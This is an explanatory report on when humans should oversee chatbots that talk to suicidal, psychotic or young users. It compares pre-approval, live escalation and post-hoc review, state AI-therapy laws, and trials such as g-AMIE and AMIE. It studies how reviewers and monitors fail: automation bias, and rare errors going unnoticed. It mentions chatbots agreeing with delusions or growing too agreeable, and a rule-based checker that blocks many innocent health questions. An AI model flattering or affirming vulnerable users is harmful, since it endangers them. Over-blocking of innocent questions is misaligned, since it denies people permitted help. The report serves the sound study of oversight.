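# Choosing when humans oversee chatbots that talk to vulnerable people

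## What human oversight of a chatbot conversation involves

Chatbots built on large language models, programs that generate text from patterns in vast collections of writing, will discuss almost anything at any hour. Some of their users are suicidal, delusional, seriously ill or very young. *AI and Suicide Prevention* (Saltz and Leibowicz, 2026), a primer for the nonprofit Partnership on AI, cites several families who allege that a chatbot contributed to a suicide. Human oversight is one safeguard against such harm. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines it as deliberate human activity to reduce an AI system's risks, in which one or more people monitor the system and intervene when professional judgment, established criteria or the law requires it.

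A chatbot's operator can involve humans at three points. Under pre-approval, a human must accept, edit or reject a reply before the user sees it. In live escalation, a human steps in during the conversation, or shortly after a dangerous message, because someone was watching or software flagged a problem. In post-hoc review, people read or analyse finished conversations to find failures and correct the system. The timing determines which mistakes a human can still prevent and how many conversations a given number of staff can cover.

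### Who is vulnerable, and how many of them use chatbots

The vulnerable groups here are people in suicidal crisis, minors, people with psychosis, eating disorders or dementia, and victims of violence. These groups overlap, and they need different things from an overseer. Someone in psychosis may not recognise that anything is wrong, while someone who is suicidal may know but hide it. Saltz and Leibowicz note that many people avoid disclosing suicidal thoughts for fear of involuntary hospitalisation. A person with early dementia may need a relative nearby even to set up the software.

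The best-known estimate comes from OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT. *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimated that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's users in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. About 0.07% show possible signs of psychosis or mania, and 0.15% show signs of unusually strong emotional attachment to the chatbot. These shares can't be added together because some users fall into more than one category. ChatGPT then had more than 800 million weekly users. The Australian Psychological Society's *ChatGPT sees one million users in mental distress* puts the numbers at 1.2 million people with signs of suicidal planning and 560,000 with possible psychosis or mania. NPR's *ChatGPT has a feature to help those in crisis* (2026) reports that more than a million users a week discuss suicide and self-harm,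 but that estimate uses the same OpenAI data, so it doesn't independently confirm the figures.

ChatGPT's user base has since grown, passing 1.2 billion a week by December 2026, according to a Bloomberg report relayed by DoNews in *ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿*. If the 2025 shares still held, about 1.8 million people a week would show explicit signs of suicidal planning and 840,000 would show signs of possible psychosis or mania. That assumption is very uncertain, because OpenAI warned that its estimates might change materially as its methods and users changed. The estimates also cover only one company's product.

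RAND's *Nearly 1 in 5 U.S. Adolescents and Young Adults Use AI Chatbots* (2026) reports that 19.2% of people aged 12 to 21 in the United States had asked a chatbot for advice or help when they felt sad, angry, nervous or stressed. That share, about 8.2 million people, was up from 13.1% a year earlier and close to the 19.8% who had seen a mental health professional. HealthDay's *Nearly 1 in 5 young people turn to AI chatbots* (2026) reports that 63% of those who used chatbots this way had told nobody, so the parents and teachers who might ordinarily notice trouble do not know these conversations are happening.

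The Youth Endowment Fund's *AI and Teenagers* surveyed nearly 11,000 children aged 13 to 17 in England and Wales and found that one in four had turned to chatbots for mental health support. The share was 38% among children who had been victims of serious violence, according to The Independent's *One in four teens turning to AI chatbots for mental health support*. OpenAI's release had no separate figures for eating disorders or dementia.

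### One exchange on a clock

In an invented case, an adult tells a general-purpose chatbot at 23:10:00 that everyone would be better off without them. A safety classifier, a program that is often a second language model, first scores the message for signs of danger. The main model then drafts an answer, and another classifier may check the draft. The answer is on the screen by 23:10:04.

Pre-approval means that a person checks the chatbot's draft reply before the user sees it. In most products, only software operates at that stage. *Safety Mechanisms and Risk Mitigation in Generative AI Mental Health Chatbots* (Olisaeloka, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes an unusually full set of software safeguards in a trial version of Woebot, a mental health chatbot. A classifier screened the user's message, a search step looked for an answer in a curated library, a language model wrote the reply,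 and a final set of classifiers filtered out hate, sexual violence and self-harm language. A human approver would review the reply after all these steps, while the user waited.

At 23:11 the person writes again, and the conversation runs until 23:50. Live escalation can happen during the conversation or soon after it. One real example is the optional ChatGPT feature that OpenAI launched in May 2026 and described in *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026). An adult user names a friend or relative in advance. If automated monitoring detects talk of self-harm that suggests a serious safety concern, ChatGPT tells the user that it may notify this contact and suggests ways to start a conversation with them. A small team of trained people then reviews the case, and if they share the concern, the contact receives a short message that includes none of the chat. OpenAI aims to finish the review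 in under an hour. In this invented example, a review that began with the first message could end as late as 00:10, twenty minutes after the person had closed the app. OpenAI's help page, *Trusted contacts in ChatGPT*, states that the feature is not an emergency service.

Post-hoc review starts after a conversation has ended, perhaps the next morning or a month later, and the same person may come back every night in the meantime. *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026) gives a lower-stakes example, a three-month study in which tutors read logs of students' chats with an AI and gave structured feedback on its answers. Such feedback can improve the answers later students read but can't change those that students have already received.

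*Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) classifies oversight by what would happen if the human did nothing, which draws sharper lines than timing does. The human is a "gate" if nothing goes out without their approval, and a "switch" if the system carries on by default unless they step in. Pre-approval is a gate, and the other two timings are switches. Baum and Laux distinguish among switches by whether a human can act before the output takes effect, however many minutes that allows. Live escalation comes too late for the reply that set off the alarm, which the user has already read, but it may be in time for the rest of the conversation. It can therefore be called repair or prevention, depending on whether the concern is that reply or the rest of the conversation.

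Much of the literature uses other names for roughly the same positions. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) distinguishes a human "in the loop", who approves each decision, from one "on the loop", who monitors and handles exceptions, and one "over the loop", who sets objectives and reviews aggregate performance. It recommends combining the three according to the stakes, with a human in the loop for vulnerable populations. This assumes the operator knows which users are vulnerable. A clinic finds out when it enrols a patient, but the operator of a general chatbot has to infer it from the conversation, and the chatbot may have sent several replies by then.

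### Automatic filters are a different thing

Software can act at each of these points with no human involved. Saltz and Leibowicz surveyed what the large AI companies had made public by February 2026. A classifier in Anthropic's Claude triggers a banner with crisis resources. When a prompt looks highly likely to concern suicide or self-harm, Google's Gemini redirects the user to such resources and does not continue the conversation. Meta supplies a classifier that outside developers can choose to switch on. Some cases of imminent threat might go to human review teams, but Saltz and Leibowicz knew of no company that was then passing self-harm cases to direct human support or to the police. Trusted Contact partly changed this three months later. An employee reads the conversation and a friend hears about it, but no professional joins it.

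A banner may help someone, but it isn't human oversight as Gaube and colleagues define it, because nobody at the company has looked at anything. Their definition does allow for technical support. A classifier becomes part of human oversight when it sends an alert, meaning a flag that goes to a person who must decide what to do. Clare R, a German mental health chatbot in the review by Olisaeloka and colleagues, deliberately uses a filter that flags too much, and human moderators sort through the flags.

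### What the overseer is looking at

"Reviewing the chatbot" can mean reading one reply, one whole conversation, or one person's history over months, or examining the system's behaviour across all its users. A reviewer working at one of these levels can miss danger that is visible only at another. For example, a question about a medicine may seem harmless on its own but alarming if the person expressed despair earlier in the conversation or in a previous one.

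OpenAI built an automatic remedy for this, described in *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026). A separate model writes short factual notes, called safety summaries, about earlier signs of danger. ChatGPT keeps them for a limited time and uses them only when there is a serious safety concern. In OpenAI's own tests on deliberately difficult cases, the combined changes improved the rate of safe responses to suicide and self-harm by 50% within long single conversations, and by 39% where the signs were in separate conversations. Gains of that size suggest that the chatbot had been missing a lot when it considered each request by itself. A human approver who sees only the latest exchange would lack the same context.

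Even a full account history can leave out past self-harm and suicide attempts. Saltz and Leibowicz write that these are the strongest predictors of a later suicide, and that most AI systems have no access to a person's record of them.

People can also oversee the system as a whole. Gaube and colleagues distinguish real-time oversight, where someone corrects or halts a single output, from systemic oversight, where people study the system's overall behaviour, often over days or weeks, and retrain or redesign it. If an update makes a chatbot slightly too agreeable to everyone, each conversation may look acceptable, and reviewers will notice the change only by comparing thousands of them.

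### How to tell whether a check works

Arguments about timing often use four measurements. Sensitivity is the share of dangerous cases that a check flags. Specificity is the share of harmless cases that it leaves alone. Positive predictive value is the share of flagged cases that are actually dangerous, and the lower it is, the more of a human reviewer's day goes to false alarms. Latency is the time between a message and the response to it, whether from the chatbot or from a human. In the invented case, it is four seconds for the first reply and up to an hour for the review.

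When dangerous messages are rare, even an accurate classifier can produce mostly false alarms. OpenAI estimated that 0.05% of ChatGPT messages, or 500 in every million, contain explicit or implicit signs of suicidal thoughts or intent. Suppose a classifier has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 99%. It flags 450 of the 500 and misses 50. It also flags 1% of the other 999,500 messages, which is 9,995 false alarms. The positive predictive value is 450 out of 10,445, or about 4%, so a reviewer would open about 23 conversations to find one that mattered. Raising the specificity to 99.9% would increase the value to about 31%. In a clinical service where one message in ten shows such signs, the original classifier would have a positive predictive value of 91%. A positive predictive value from a clinic therefore needs recalculating before anyone applies it to a general chatbot.

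It is hard to judge which cases are truly dangerous. Saltz and Leibowicz quote Robert Litman, co-founder of the first suicide prevention center, who estimated that of a hundred people at high risk, only three or four would die by suicide over the next couple of years. Experts also disagree about what a good reply looks like. When OpenAI had clinicians rate chatbot responses to sensitive conversations, the clinicians agreed with one another 71% to 77% of the time. Because a check is scored against human judgments, it cannot score much better than the consistency of those judgments allows.

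### Who is there to call

General-purpose chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini serve everyone and have no clinical relationship with their users. Companion apps such as Character.AI and Replika offer an ongoing relationship with an artificial character, so a user may confide a great deal without a clinician involved. Developers build clinical tools, a much smaller group, for treatment or support and sometimes place them inside a health service. An alert usually has an obvious recipient only in this group. A clinician who provides therapy also has a duty of care and legal rules about when to act, and no equivalent binds a chatbot company's reviewer in the same way.

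Human monitoring does not appear to be routine in the clinical group. Olisaeloka and colleagues reviewed 21 studies, from eleven countries, of purpose-built mental health chatbots that generate their own text. They name seven with some human presence during use. To find the studies, they searched seven databases and search engines up to July 2025 and screened 1,899 records.

| Chatbot | Users | What humans did |
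|---|---|---|
| Limbic Care | Patients in group therapy in Britain's National Health Service | Clinicians monitored conversations for harmful responses |
| Therabot | US adults with depression, anxiety or eating disorders | Clinicians supervised all responses and stepped in 13 times |
| VCounselor | People in China with mild distress | Trained counsellors supervised replies in real time |
| ExpandXR | US first responders with post-traumatic stress disorder | Therapists watched the AI characters and could stop a session |
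| Clare R | Adults with anxiety, depression or loneliness | Moderators reviewed flagged content |
| Emohaa | Adults in China with depression and anxiety | Moderators monitored conversations and reviewed flagged content |
| ComPeer | Stressed university students in China | Researchers stayed in touch with participants |

Including ComPeer is generous. Most of the other studies reported no human monitoring during use. Some of those chatbots may have had unreported monitoring, and the review under-represents commercial products, whose makers do not always publish their safety arrangements. Even so, human monitoring was uncommon among the tools where a clinician is easiest to find.

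The people being monitored were also not those at greatest risk. Five of the 21 studies excluded people with suicidal thoughts. The Therabot trial also excluded people with mania or psychosis, and the Emohaa trial excluded anyone already in therapy or on psychiatric medication. General-purpose chatbots don't screen users this way.

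## The case for approving replies before they are sent

Human review can keep a harmful reply from reaching someone only if it happens before the reply is sent. A chatbot might give someone with an eating disorder a calorie target, or agree with a man in psychosis that his neighbours are poisoning him. If a reviewer catches the reply an hour later, the person may already have acted on it, and may never open the app again to read a correction. Supporters of pre-approval therefore want replies checked first, even if this slows every answer.

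Requiring approval also means that if the reviewer is asleep or overloaded, the draft stays unsent. That is clearly the safer default when someone asks about doubling a dose of medication, but less clearly so when someone has just written that they want to die, because silence can also do harm.

The remaining argument is about responsibility. Mario Treto Jr., who heads the Illinois Department of Financial and Professional Regulation, told Newsday that the state wanted only licensed therapists to provide therapy. According to testimony to the Maine Legislature for a similar bill, the core tasks of therapy depend on a professional's training, experience, judgment and ethical decision-making, which an AI tool should not replace. A licensing board can also discipline a therapist for treating someone badly, whereas no individual professional is accountable for an unsupervised chatbot's bad advice.

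### What the state laws require

Illinois turned this argument into law in August 2025. The state's *Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act* forbids anyone to offer therapy to the public, including through internet-based AI, unless a licensed professional conducts it. The professional may use AI for tasks such as scheduling, billing and record-keeping, and remains fully responsible for its output. AI may generate therapeutic recommendations or treatment plans only if the professional reviews and approves them. AI may not make independent therapeutic decisions, hold therapeutic conversations with clients or detect emotions or mental states. Each violation carries a penalty of up to $10,000.

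The Act therefore requires pre-approval for plans and bans AI conversation outright. It is less clear whether a therapist may send a reply drafted by an AI. A therapist who edits and sends the draft is arguably the one talking to the client, but the Act limits AI assistance to administrative work and "supplementary support", both defined as tasks that involve no therapeutic communication. Read literally, the ban on detecting mental states could also stop a therapist from using a safety classifier to spot suicidal messages, which would hamper live escalation in clinical care.

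Nevada passed its ban two months before Illinois, and five more states acted in 2026. Ruder (2026), in *The 7 states that ban AI therapy chatbots*, counts all seven together, but their rules on approval differ a good deal.

Maine's law is the closest to the Illinois model. The governor signed the Maine Legislature's *An Act to Regulate the Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) in April, and it took effect in July. According to the law firm Orrick, it bars AI from therapeutic communication, like the Illinois law, and requires a professional to review and approve any recommendations or treatment plans that AI generates.

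Colorado is slightly less restrictive. Under the Colorado General Assembly's *Concerning Restrictions on the Use of Artificial Intelligence Relating to Psychotherapy Services* (2026), AI may take part in a therapeutic conversation if the professional and the client both actively participate in real time. Reviewing the interaction afterward doesn't count, so a therapist who let an AI talk to a client overnight and read the transcript the next morning would be breaking the law. Treatment plans need approval there as well.

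The broadest approval duty is in Vermont. The Vermont General Assembly's *An act relating to regulating the use of artificial intelligence* (2026), which is meant to prevent harms including death by suicide, lets mental health professionals use AI tools if they review and approve "any mental health services". Its definition of therapeutic communication includes reassurance or empathy offered as clinical support to someone in distress, so the duty could cover a single comforting sentence. The Act doesn't settle whether a professional must approve each message or may approve a tool once for all its messages.

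Rhode Island, by contrast, does not require a professional to approve each reply. The Rhode Island General Assembly's *Oversight of Artificial Intelligence Technology in Mental Health Care Act* (2026) bars AI from determining treatment plans but lets it talk to a client who has consented and has an established relationship with a professional. The professional must exercise "reasonable therapeutic oversight". Becker's Behavioral Health's *5 states restrict AI therapy chatbots in 2026* (2026) gives the Act's start date as January 2027, but the bill took effect on passage, and Nixon Peabody's *Rhode Island joins the wave of states regulating AI in healthcare* (2026) gives 22 June 2026.

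The laws in the other two states have less to do with approval. Tennessee prohibits AI systems that present themselves as qualified mental health professionals, according to Becker's Behavioral Health. Nevada bans AI therapy and requires licensed providers to check what AI produces for them before they rely on it (Lopopolo, 2026, *U.S. states are all over the map*). California's Senate Bill 903 would have required a licensed professional to validate AI-generated advice (So, 2026, *California pitches bill to block use of artificial intelligence chatbots*), but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it (The Professions Cloud, 2026, *California Vetoed Its AI Therapy Bill (SB 903)*).

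These statutes agree less about responsibility than the argument for them suggests. Illinois holds the professional responsible for everything the AI produces. Rhode Island exempts professionals from responsibility for outputs that the vendor controls, and Colorado leaves responsibility for system defects with the developer or deployer under consumer protection law. These limits are reasonable because a therapist can't inspect a language model, but they mean that a licensed professional who approves a reply isn't always responsible for the AI's mistakes.

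The laws also don't cover most of the conversations that prompted them. They govern licensed professionals and anyone who offers therapy to the public, and the Illinois Act exempts self-help materials that don't purport to be therapy. A company that never presents its general-purpose chatbot as a therapist can argue that the laws don't apply to it. Newsday reported that the makers of Ash, an AI therapy app, blocked users in Illinois and complained to them that the law was "leaving unregulated chatbots it intended to regulate free to cause harm". Ash's makers have a commercial interest in saying so, but the wording of the statute gives the complaint some support. Rhode Island has a separate law for companion apps, which requires crisis protocols but doesn't require anyone to approve replies.

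### Approving every message

Koko, an online service where people support one another through text messages, tried the strictest form of pre-approval with real users. In January 2023 its co-founder Rob Morris announced on Twitter that GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model, had helped write replies to about 4,000 people, with human supporters supervising its drafts. He said recipients rated these messages significantly higher than ones humans wrote alone, and response times halved, to well under a minute. Koko soon withdrew the feature. Morris wrote that the messages stopped working once people learned that a machine had helped write them, and critics attacked the company for experimenting on distressed people without proper consent.

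Those ratings measured how much people liked the messages, not whether the supporters stopped any dangerous ones, which is the purpose of pre-approval. Morris's explanation for the withdrawal also may not generalise. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* (Hu, Guo and colleagues, 2025) describes a survey of 1,455 people who compared replies to invented medical questions. They preferred the AI-drafted replies to the physicians' own even when they knew about the AI, although knowing lowered their satisfaction slightly. However, reading a reply to an invented patient is different from learning that AI helped write a message that comforted you.

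Most of the evidence on message-by-message approval comes from patient portals, the secure websites where patients write to their clinics. In several large American health systems, AI now drafts replies that clinicians can send, edit or replace. Hu and colleagues reviewed 23 studies of such drafting. In real clinics, clinicians used only 12% of the drafts in one health system and 20% in another. In a trial with primary care physicians, drafts increased reading time and reply length but did not reduce the time spent replying. Another group of clinicians saved no time but reported less mental load and exhaustion, which may matter more to tired doctors than saving time.

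These low rates of use are mildly encouraging for pre-approval, because they show that clinicians don't approve every draft automatically. The drafts needed checking, since in a simulation with 100 invented messages from cancer patients, physicians judged that about 7% of the AI's drafts risked severe harm or death if sent unedited. In a small study of angry or upset messages, researchers concluded that AI drafts could make an emotional exchange worse. Most of these experiments used models from 2023 and 2024, and newer models probably make fewer such mistakes.

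Rejecting a draft adds little work for a clinician, who has to answer the patient anyway. But a companion app's reviewer at three in the morning has no reply of their own ready to send instead, and the user may send another forty messages before dawn.

### Letting the AI talk and a physician authorise the advice

A less demanding form of pre-approval lets the AI talk freely and requires approval only for its advice. *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) describes such a system, built at Google and named g-AMIE, for "guardrailed" Articulate Medical Intelligence Explorer.

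g-AMIE begins by interviewing the patient in writing. It takes a medical history, forms a provisional list of diagnoses and asks further questions to tell them apart. Then it summarises the patient's answers and invites corrections. Throughout, a separate program screens each reply before the patient sees it, looking for individualised medical advice, which means a diagnosis or a recommendation tailored to that patient. If the program finds any, it rewrites the reply, making at most three attempts so that the patient isn't left waiting. A patient who asks whether the problem could be cancer learns only that the system can't discuss specific possibilities yet.

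After the interview, g-AMIE writes a SOAP note, a common format for clinical summaries. Its four sections cover what the patient reported (subjective), measurable findings (objective), the likely diagnoses (assessment) and the next steps (plan). g-AMIE also drafts a message telling the patient the proposed diagnosis and plan.

An overseeing physician then opens a screen called the clinician cockpit, which shows the transcript, the note and the draft message side by side. The physician can edit the note and the message, and either releases the message or asks for a follow-up consultation. Because the interview has already finished, the physician can do this at any time. The patient gets no diagnosis or treatment plan until a physician has authorised it.

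Vedadi and colleagues tested the arrangement on 60 invented cases. Actors played each patient three times, once with g-AMIE, once with an early-career physician, and once with a nurse practitioner or physician assistant. Like g-AMIE, the human interviewers had to withhold advice. Experienced physicians then reviewed every case without knowing who or what had conducted the interview, and an independent panel of physicians rated the results.

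| Result over 60 cases | g-AMIE | Nurse practitioners and physician assistants | Early-career physicians |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interview contained no individualised advice | 90.0% | 91.7% | 71.7% |
| Overseeing physician accepted the message, edited or not | 93.3% | 93.3% | 80.0% |
| Leading diagnosis was correct | 81.7% | 63.3% | 53.3% |
| Edits failed to improve the diagnosis | 93.3% | 83.3% | 80.0% |

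g-AMIE did its part well, asking about more warning symptoms than either human group, and the actors preferred talking to it. The physicians overseeing it did much less well. They accepted 93.3% of its messages, but the independent panel judged that they had not edited the message appropriately in 43.3% of cases. Their edits lowered the quality of the diagnosis in 13 of the 60 cases (21.7%), raised it in 4 (6.7%) and left it about the same in 43.

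Vedadi and colleagues offer several explanations. The physicians had no training in the task and could not use the screen to put a quick question to the patient. Regression to the mean may also have played a part, since a change to an already good diagnosis has more room to harm it than to help. The physicians did reliably remove details that the AI had invented. Some of their edits added safety warnings or referred the patient to more urgent care, which a score for diagnostic quality barely reflects. These points are reasonable, and they matter here because approval for vulnerable people is meant to stop the rare disastrous message, which 60 cases can hardly measure. Even so, the gap between 93.3% accepted and 43.3% badly edited is a reason not to treat a high acceptance rate as proof that oversight is working.

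Reviewing a g-AMIE case took physicians about 40% less time than conducting a whole consultation by text. This comparison is rough because the consultation times came from an earlier study. Physicians also described reviewing as hard work, partly because the AI's notes were long.

K Health, an online clinic, already uses a related arrangement in which a chatbot conducts the first interview and a clinician must review the case before anyone issues a prescription. This approach is harder to apply to emotional support. In general medicine most of the danger lies in the diagnosis and the plan, so it makes sense to hold those back and let the rest through. Even there, the boundary is unclear. When three raters looked for individualised advice in 1,309 turns of older AI dialogues, they agreed 80% of the time. In a conversation with a frightened, paranoid person, a reply such as "you're right to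 trust your instincts" contains no diagnosis or treatment, so it would pass a check like g-AMIE's and still do the harm the check was supposed to prevent.

### Do reviewers catch the errors?

Pre-approval assumes that a qualified person will notice when a draft is bad. PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* summarises a 2025 experiment in which Biro and colleagues tested this with 20 primary care physicians in the Baltimore and Washington area. Each physician received 18 patient messages with AI-written draft replies and edited the drafts as they saw fit before "sending" them. Four of the drafts contained factual errors or harmful omissions.

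For each of the four faulty drafts, at least 13 of the 20 physicians failed to correct it. On average, a physician missed two thirds of the faulty drafts, and only one physician addressed all four. Afterwards, 90% of them described the drafts as trustworthy and 75% called them safe to use.

This was a small simulation using ordinary medical questions, and nobody's health depended on the answers. If the same rate held for a chatbot that produced ten dangerous drafts in every thousand, reviewers would stop three or four and send the rest with a professional's name attached. Stopping even three might justify the effort when the harm is a death. But an operator who assumed that reviewers stopped all ten might well drop other safeguards.

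Automation bias is the tendency to accept what a machine proposes. It can lead a reviewer to approve a wrong statement. It can also keep them from noticing an omission, because a fluent draft has already set the subject of the reply. On one patient portal, a 32-year-old woman taking a drug for acid reflux wrote that she was constantly nauseous, and the AI's draft suggested that the medication might call for changes to her diet. Her physician discarded the draft and asked whether she could be pregnant, a question that nothing in the draft would have prompted. A reviewer of mental health replies faces the same difficulty when a warm, sensible draft leaves out the question of whether the person has pills in the house.

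Errors are even harder for reviewers to catch when they are rare. In the 1940s the British psychologist Norman Mackworth had people watch a pointer move around a blank clock face and report its occasional double jumps. Within about half an hour they were missing noticeably more of them. Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues showed in 2005 that rarity alone also makes people miss more. People searching images for a target missed about 7% of the targets when half the images contained one, and about 30% when only one image in a hundred did. These were visual tasks, so the percentages won't transfer to reading, but reviewers probably also miss a larger share of bad replies when those are rare. That makes the result from Biro and colleagues look optimistic, since more than one in five of their drafts was faulty. As chatbots improve, a reviewer will read hundreds of good replies between bad ones, which could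 make the human check less effective.

To help keep airport screeners alert, software inserts images of weapons into X-rays of real luggage. This also shows managers how many threats the screeners miss. A chatbot operator could similarly plant faulty drafts among the real ones and intercept any that a reviewer approved. Without a test like this, the operator has little idea what faulty replies its reviewers would approve.

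Careful reading also takes time, which AI drafts are usually meant to save. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients*, the source of the nausea example, reports a July 2026 study by Sarah Preum, Parker Seegmiller and colleagues. They analysed 146,000 portal conversations between 10,105 patients and their primary care physicians, and compared the physicians' own replies with drafts from six AI models, including Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT. The drafts were often too long, left out follow-up questions and included irrelevant or inaccurate medical details. The researchers concluded that editing a draft may take a physician longer than writing the reply from scratch. When they trained the models to match physicians' own way of writing, accuracy improved by 33% and the editing needed fell by 26%.

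The team estimated how much physicians edited by comparing texts, and has not yet timed them at work. Tim Burdick, a family physician and co-author, guessed that drafts would substantially help only once physicians changed less than 30% of the content. When reviewers expect to make fewer changes, they work faster, but they also more easily approve the rare draft that should never be sent.

### Keeping approval for a few decisions

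Defenders of pre-approval can concede most of this and still argue that people should check the decisions that matter most, such as a treatment plan, a change of medication or a discharge from care, because they get worse at checking when they check everything. A clinician who sees five such decisions in a day can read the whole conversation behind each one. Illinois, Maine and Colorado already require approval for treatment plans. With OpenAI's Trusted Contact, an employee must also approve each message before it goes to the friend or relative.

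Approving replies before they are sent works when it is easy to tell which decisions are consequential, as with a prescription. In an open conversation, software has to pick out the replies that need a human, and any it misses are sent unapproved. Some harm also builds up over many replies, with no single decisive one to hold back, as when a chatbot agrees a little more each night with someone's delusion.

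Clinicians can also approve rules in place of replies. Lyu, Wislocki and colleagues (2026), in *From Clinical Judgment to Checkable Rules*, had two doctoral trainees in clinical psychology settle what a mental health chatbot must and must not do, and then built software to enforce it. There are four checks:

- If the user is in crisis or the conversation concerns self-harm, the reply must include a recognised crisis resource.
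- If the user's distress or impairment is moderate or worse, the reply must refer them to a licensed professional.
- The reply must never give a dose or instructions for taking a medication that it names.
- Where self-harm or disordered eating is involved, the reply must not supply a numeric target or affirm the behaviour, though it may always validate the emotion.

A language model first answers fifteen factual questions about the message and the reply, such as whether the user mentions a lethal means. An exact text search answers a sixteenth, whether the reply contains the American emergency numbers 988 or 911. Fixed rules then use these answers to decide whether the software sends the reply unchanged, adds a line recommending professional help, or replaces the reply with a standard message. Lyu and colleagues used a mathematical solver to prove that the rules are consistent, and they checked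 the outcome for all 393,216 valid combinations of answers. Anyone who disputes a decision can trace it to a particular rule and answer, which is seldom possible when a tired reviewer decides on a hunch.

Consistent rules still depend on correct facts, and a language model supplies nearly all of them. Lyu and colleagues compared their rule-based system with the more usual approach, in which a language model reads the same rules and judges the reply directly. The two methods reached the same outcome in only 35.4% of 294 real conversations. The judging model called for adding a crisis resource to 55 of the 65 replies that already had one. Yet when prompted only to check whether a resource was there, the same model found it in 54 of those 55. The rule-based system can't make that error, but it raised more false crisis alarms, at a rate of 48.1% compared with 28.4% for the judging model.

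Much of its caution comes from assuming the more dangerous answer when it can't establish a fact, so it treats an unclear message as a possible crisis. The researchers tried the system on 500 health questions that resemble harmful requests but are mostly innocent. After they revised the rules and the wording of the factual questions, the share of replies it blocked rose from 6% to 16%. They showed the two clinicians how this caution affected the replies, and both chose to keep it. That may be the right choice for a clinic's own tool, but on a general chatbot a great many people asking ordinary health questions would get a standard message in return.

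These checks run automatically, and the human oversight took place earlier, when the clinicians settled the rules. Even with those rules to follow, the two clinicians agreed on whether a crisis resource was needed in 80 of 94 cases. The researchers have tested the system only on stored conversations and have not evaluated the standard messages it would substitute. It also judges each message and reply in isolation, so it could not detect that a person's messages were growing more hopeless over an evening.

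## The case for calling in a human during the conversation

A person's messages can grow more hopeless over an evening even if a reviewer would not have blocked any of the chatbot's replies. That person needs someone to notice, which live escalation is meant to ensure.

Humans seldom need to step into a chatbot's conversations. OpenAI estimates that about one ChatGPT message in 2,000 shows signs of suicidal thoughts or intent. Staff who had to approve every reply would spend nearly all their time on homework, recipes and spreadsheets. With live escalation, the chatbot answers routine messages immediately, and staff can concentrate on the few conversations where a human might make a difference.

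Speed matters in the few conversations where someone's life is at risk. Suicide prevention experts wrote to OpenAI that the most acute, life-threatening crises typically pass within 24 to 48 hours, and that human connection during that time can prevent deaths, according to *Critics slam OpenAI's parental controls while users rage, "Treat us like adults"*. A review within the hour would usually leave time to help, while one the following week would miss the crisis. Even an hour can be too long, though, because someone who already has the means at hand can act in minutes.

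A human can also do things that a better reply can't, such as correcting a mistake before the user acts on it, taking over the chat, telephoning the user, or asking a friend to visit. *She turned to ChatGPT during a mental health crisis* (Chatterjee, 2026) describes a 29-year-old woman who confided her suicide plans to a chatbot but didn't tell her therapist, parents or best friend. Mental health experts told Chatterjee that general-purpose chatbots have become much safer since the woman's death. But even if the chatbot had replied perfectly, those people wouldn't have known about her plans unless she chose to tell them.

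The drawback of live escalation is that users can't tell when a reviewer is missing, because the chat continues exactly as it would if someone had looked and found no problem. With pre-approval, they would get no reply and could see that something was wrong.

### A physician watching the whole conversation

The surest way to notice trouble is to have a professional watch the whole conversation. Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues (2026), in *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI*, did this with AMIE, the Google medical chatbot on which g-AMIE is based. Between April and November 2025, 100 adults with urgent care appointments at a Boston primary care practice each had a text conversation with AMIE up to five days before their appointment. AMIE took a medical history and then, unlike g-AMIE, directly suggested possible diagnoses for the patient to discuss with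 their doctor. No physician approved these suggestions first, so any check had to happen during the conversation.

Each patient shared their screen over a video call, and a physician followed the chat with camera and microphone off. Seven board-certified internists divided the work. They had trained on four reasons to interrupt:

- immediate concern that the patient might harm themselves or someone else
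- significant emotional distress related to the AI
- a potential for clinical harm, in the physician's judgment
- a request from the patient to end the session.

When the chat ended, the physician talked to the patient, answered questions and corrected anything AMIE had got wrong. The team tested this process with ten patients first, then paused recruitment to read the transcripts and check that the supervision was working.

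The physicians stopped none of the 100 conversations but spoke up in three. One asked about symptoms to rule out an emergency, one explained when the patient should seek emergency care, and one corrected AMIE's statement that a past operation was still to come. The first two are things a careful doctor adds to a consultation that is going reasonably well, so counting only the stops understates what the physicians contributed.

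The study recorded no stops in 100 conversations, which is compatible with a true rate of anything up to about 3%. If a share *p* of all such conversations needed stopping, the chance of seeing none in 100 would be (1 − *p*)^100. That chance is 37% if the true rate is 1%, and falls to just under 5%, the usual cut-off for calling a result implausible, if the true rate is 3%. To lower the limit to one in a thousand, researchers would need about 3,000 conversations without a stop.

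Even the 3% applies only to patients like these. Brodeur and colleagues excluded people whose complaint concerned their mental health, because nobody had validated AMIE for psychiatric problems. They also excluded pregnant patients and anyone who needed emergency care. Still, one of the 114 people who began a chat raised a mental health concern partway through, because they wanted to discuss something other than the reason recorded for their visit. This suggests that a service can't rely on screening to keep vulnerable users out.

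The patients also knew that someone was watching, which Brodeur and colleagues acknowledge may have changed how they behaved. This hardly matters for a question about a sore knee, but someone who fears involuntary hospitalisation might leave out what the physician was there to catch.

Watching this closely occupied a physician for every conversation, and that physician could have conducted it personally. Brodeur and colleagues call the method resource intensive and defend it as a gold standard for safety, which is fair for an early trial. It also required a laptop or desktop computer, so someone in distress at night with only a phone could not have taken part. About 7% of enrolled patients couldn't finish because of technical trouble.

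The physicians interviewed afterwards said they had mostly just observed. Seven people shared 100 conversations, or about 14 each, which was probably too few for their attention to fade as it did for Mackworth's observers. A full-time supervisor's attention would be more likely to fade if they went months without having to stop a conversation.

### Reading each reply soon after it is sent

One clinician can cover several conversations if the checks can lag slightly behind them. *Conversational Medical AI* (Lizée, Beaucoté and colleagues, 2024) describes such an arrangement at Alan, a French health insurer that runs a medical advice chat for its members. In 2024 Alan added a chatbot called Mo. Patients with a question can start with Mo or wait for a doctor.

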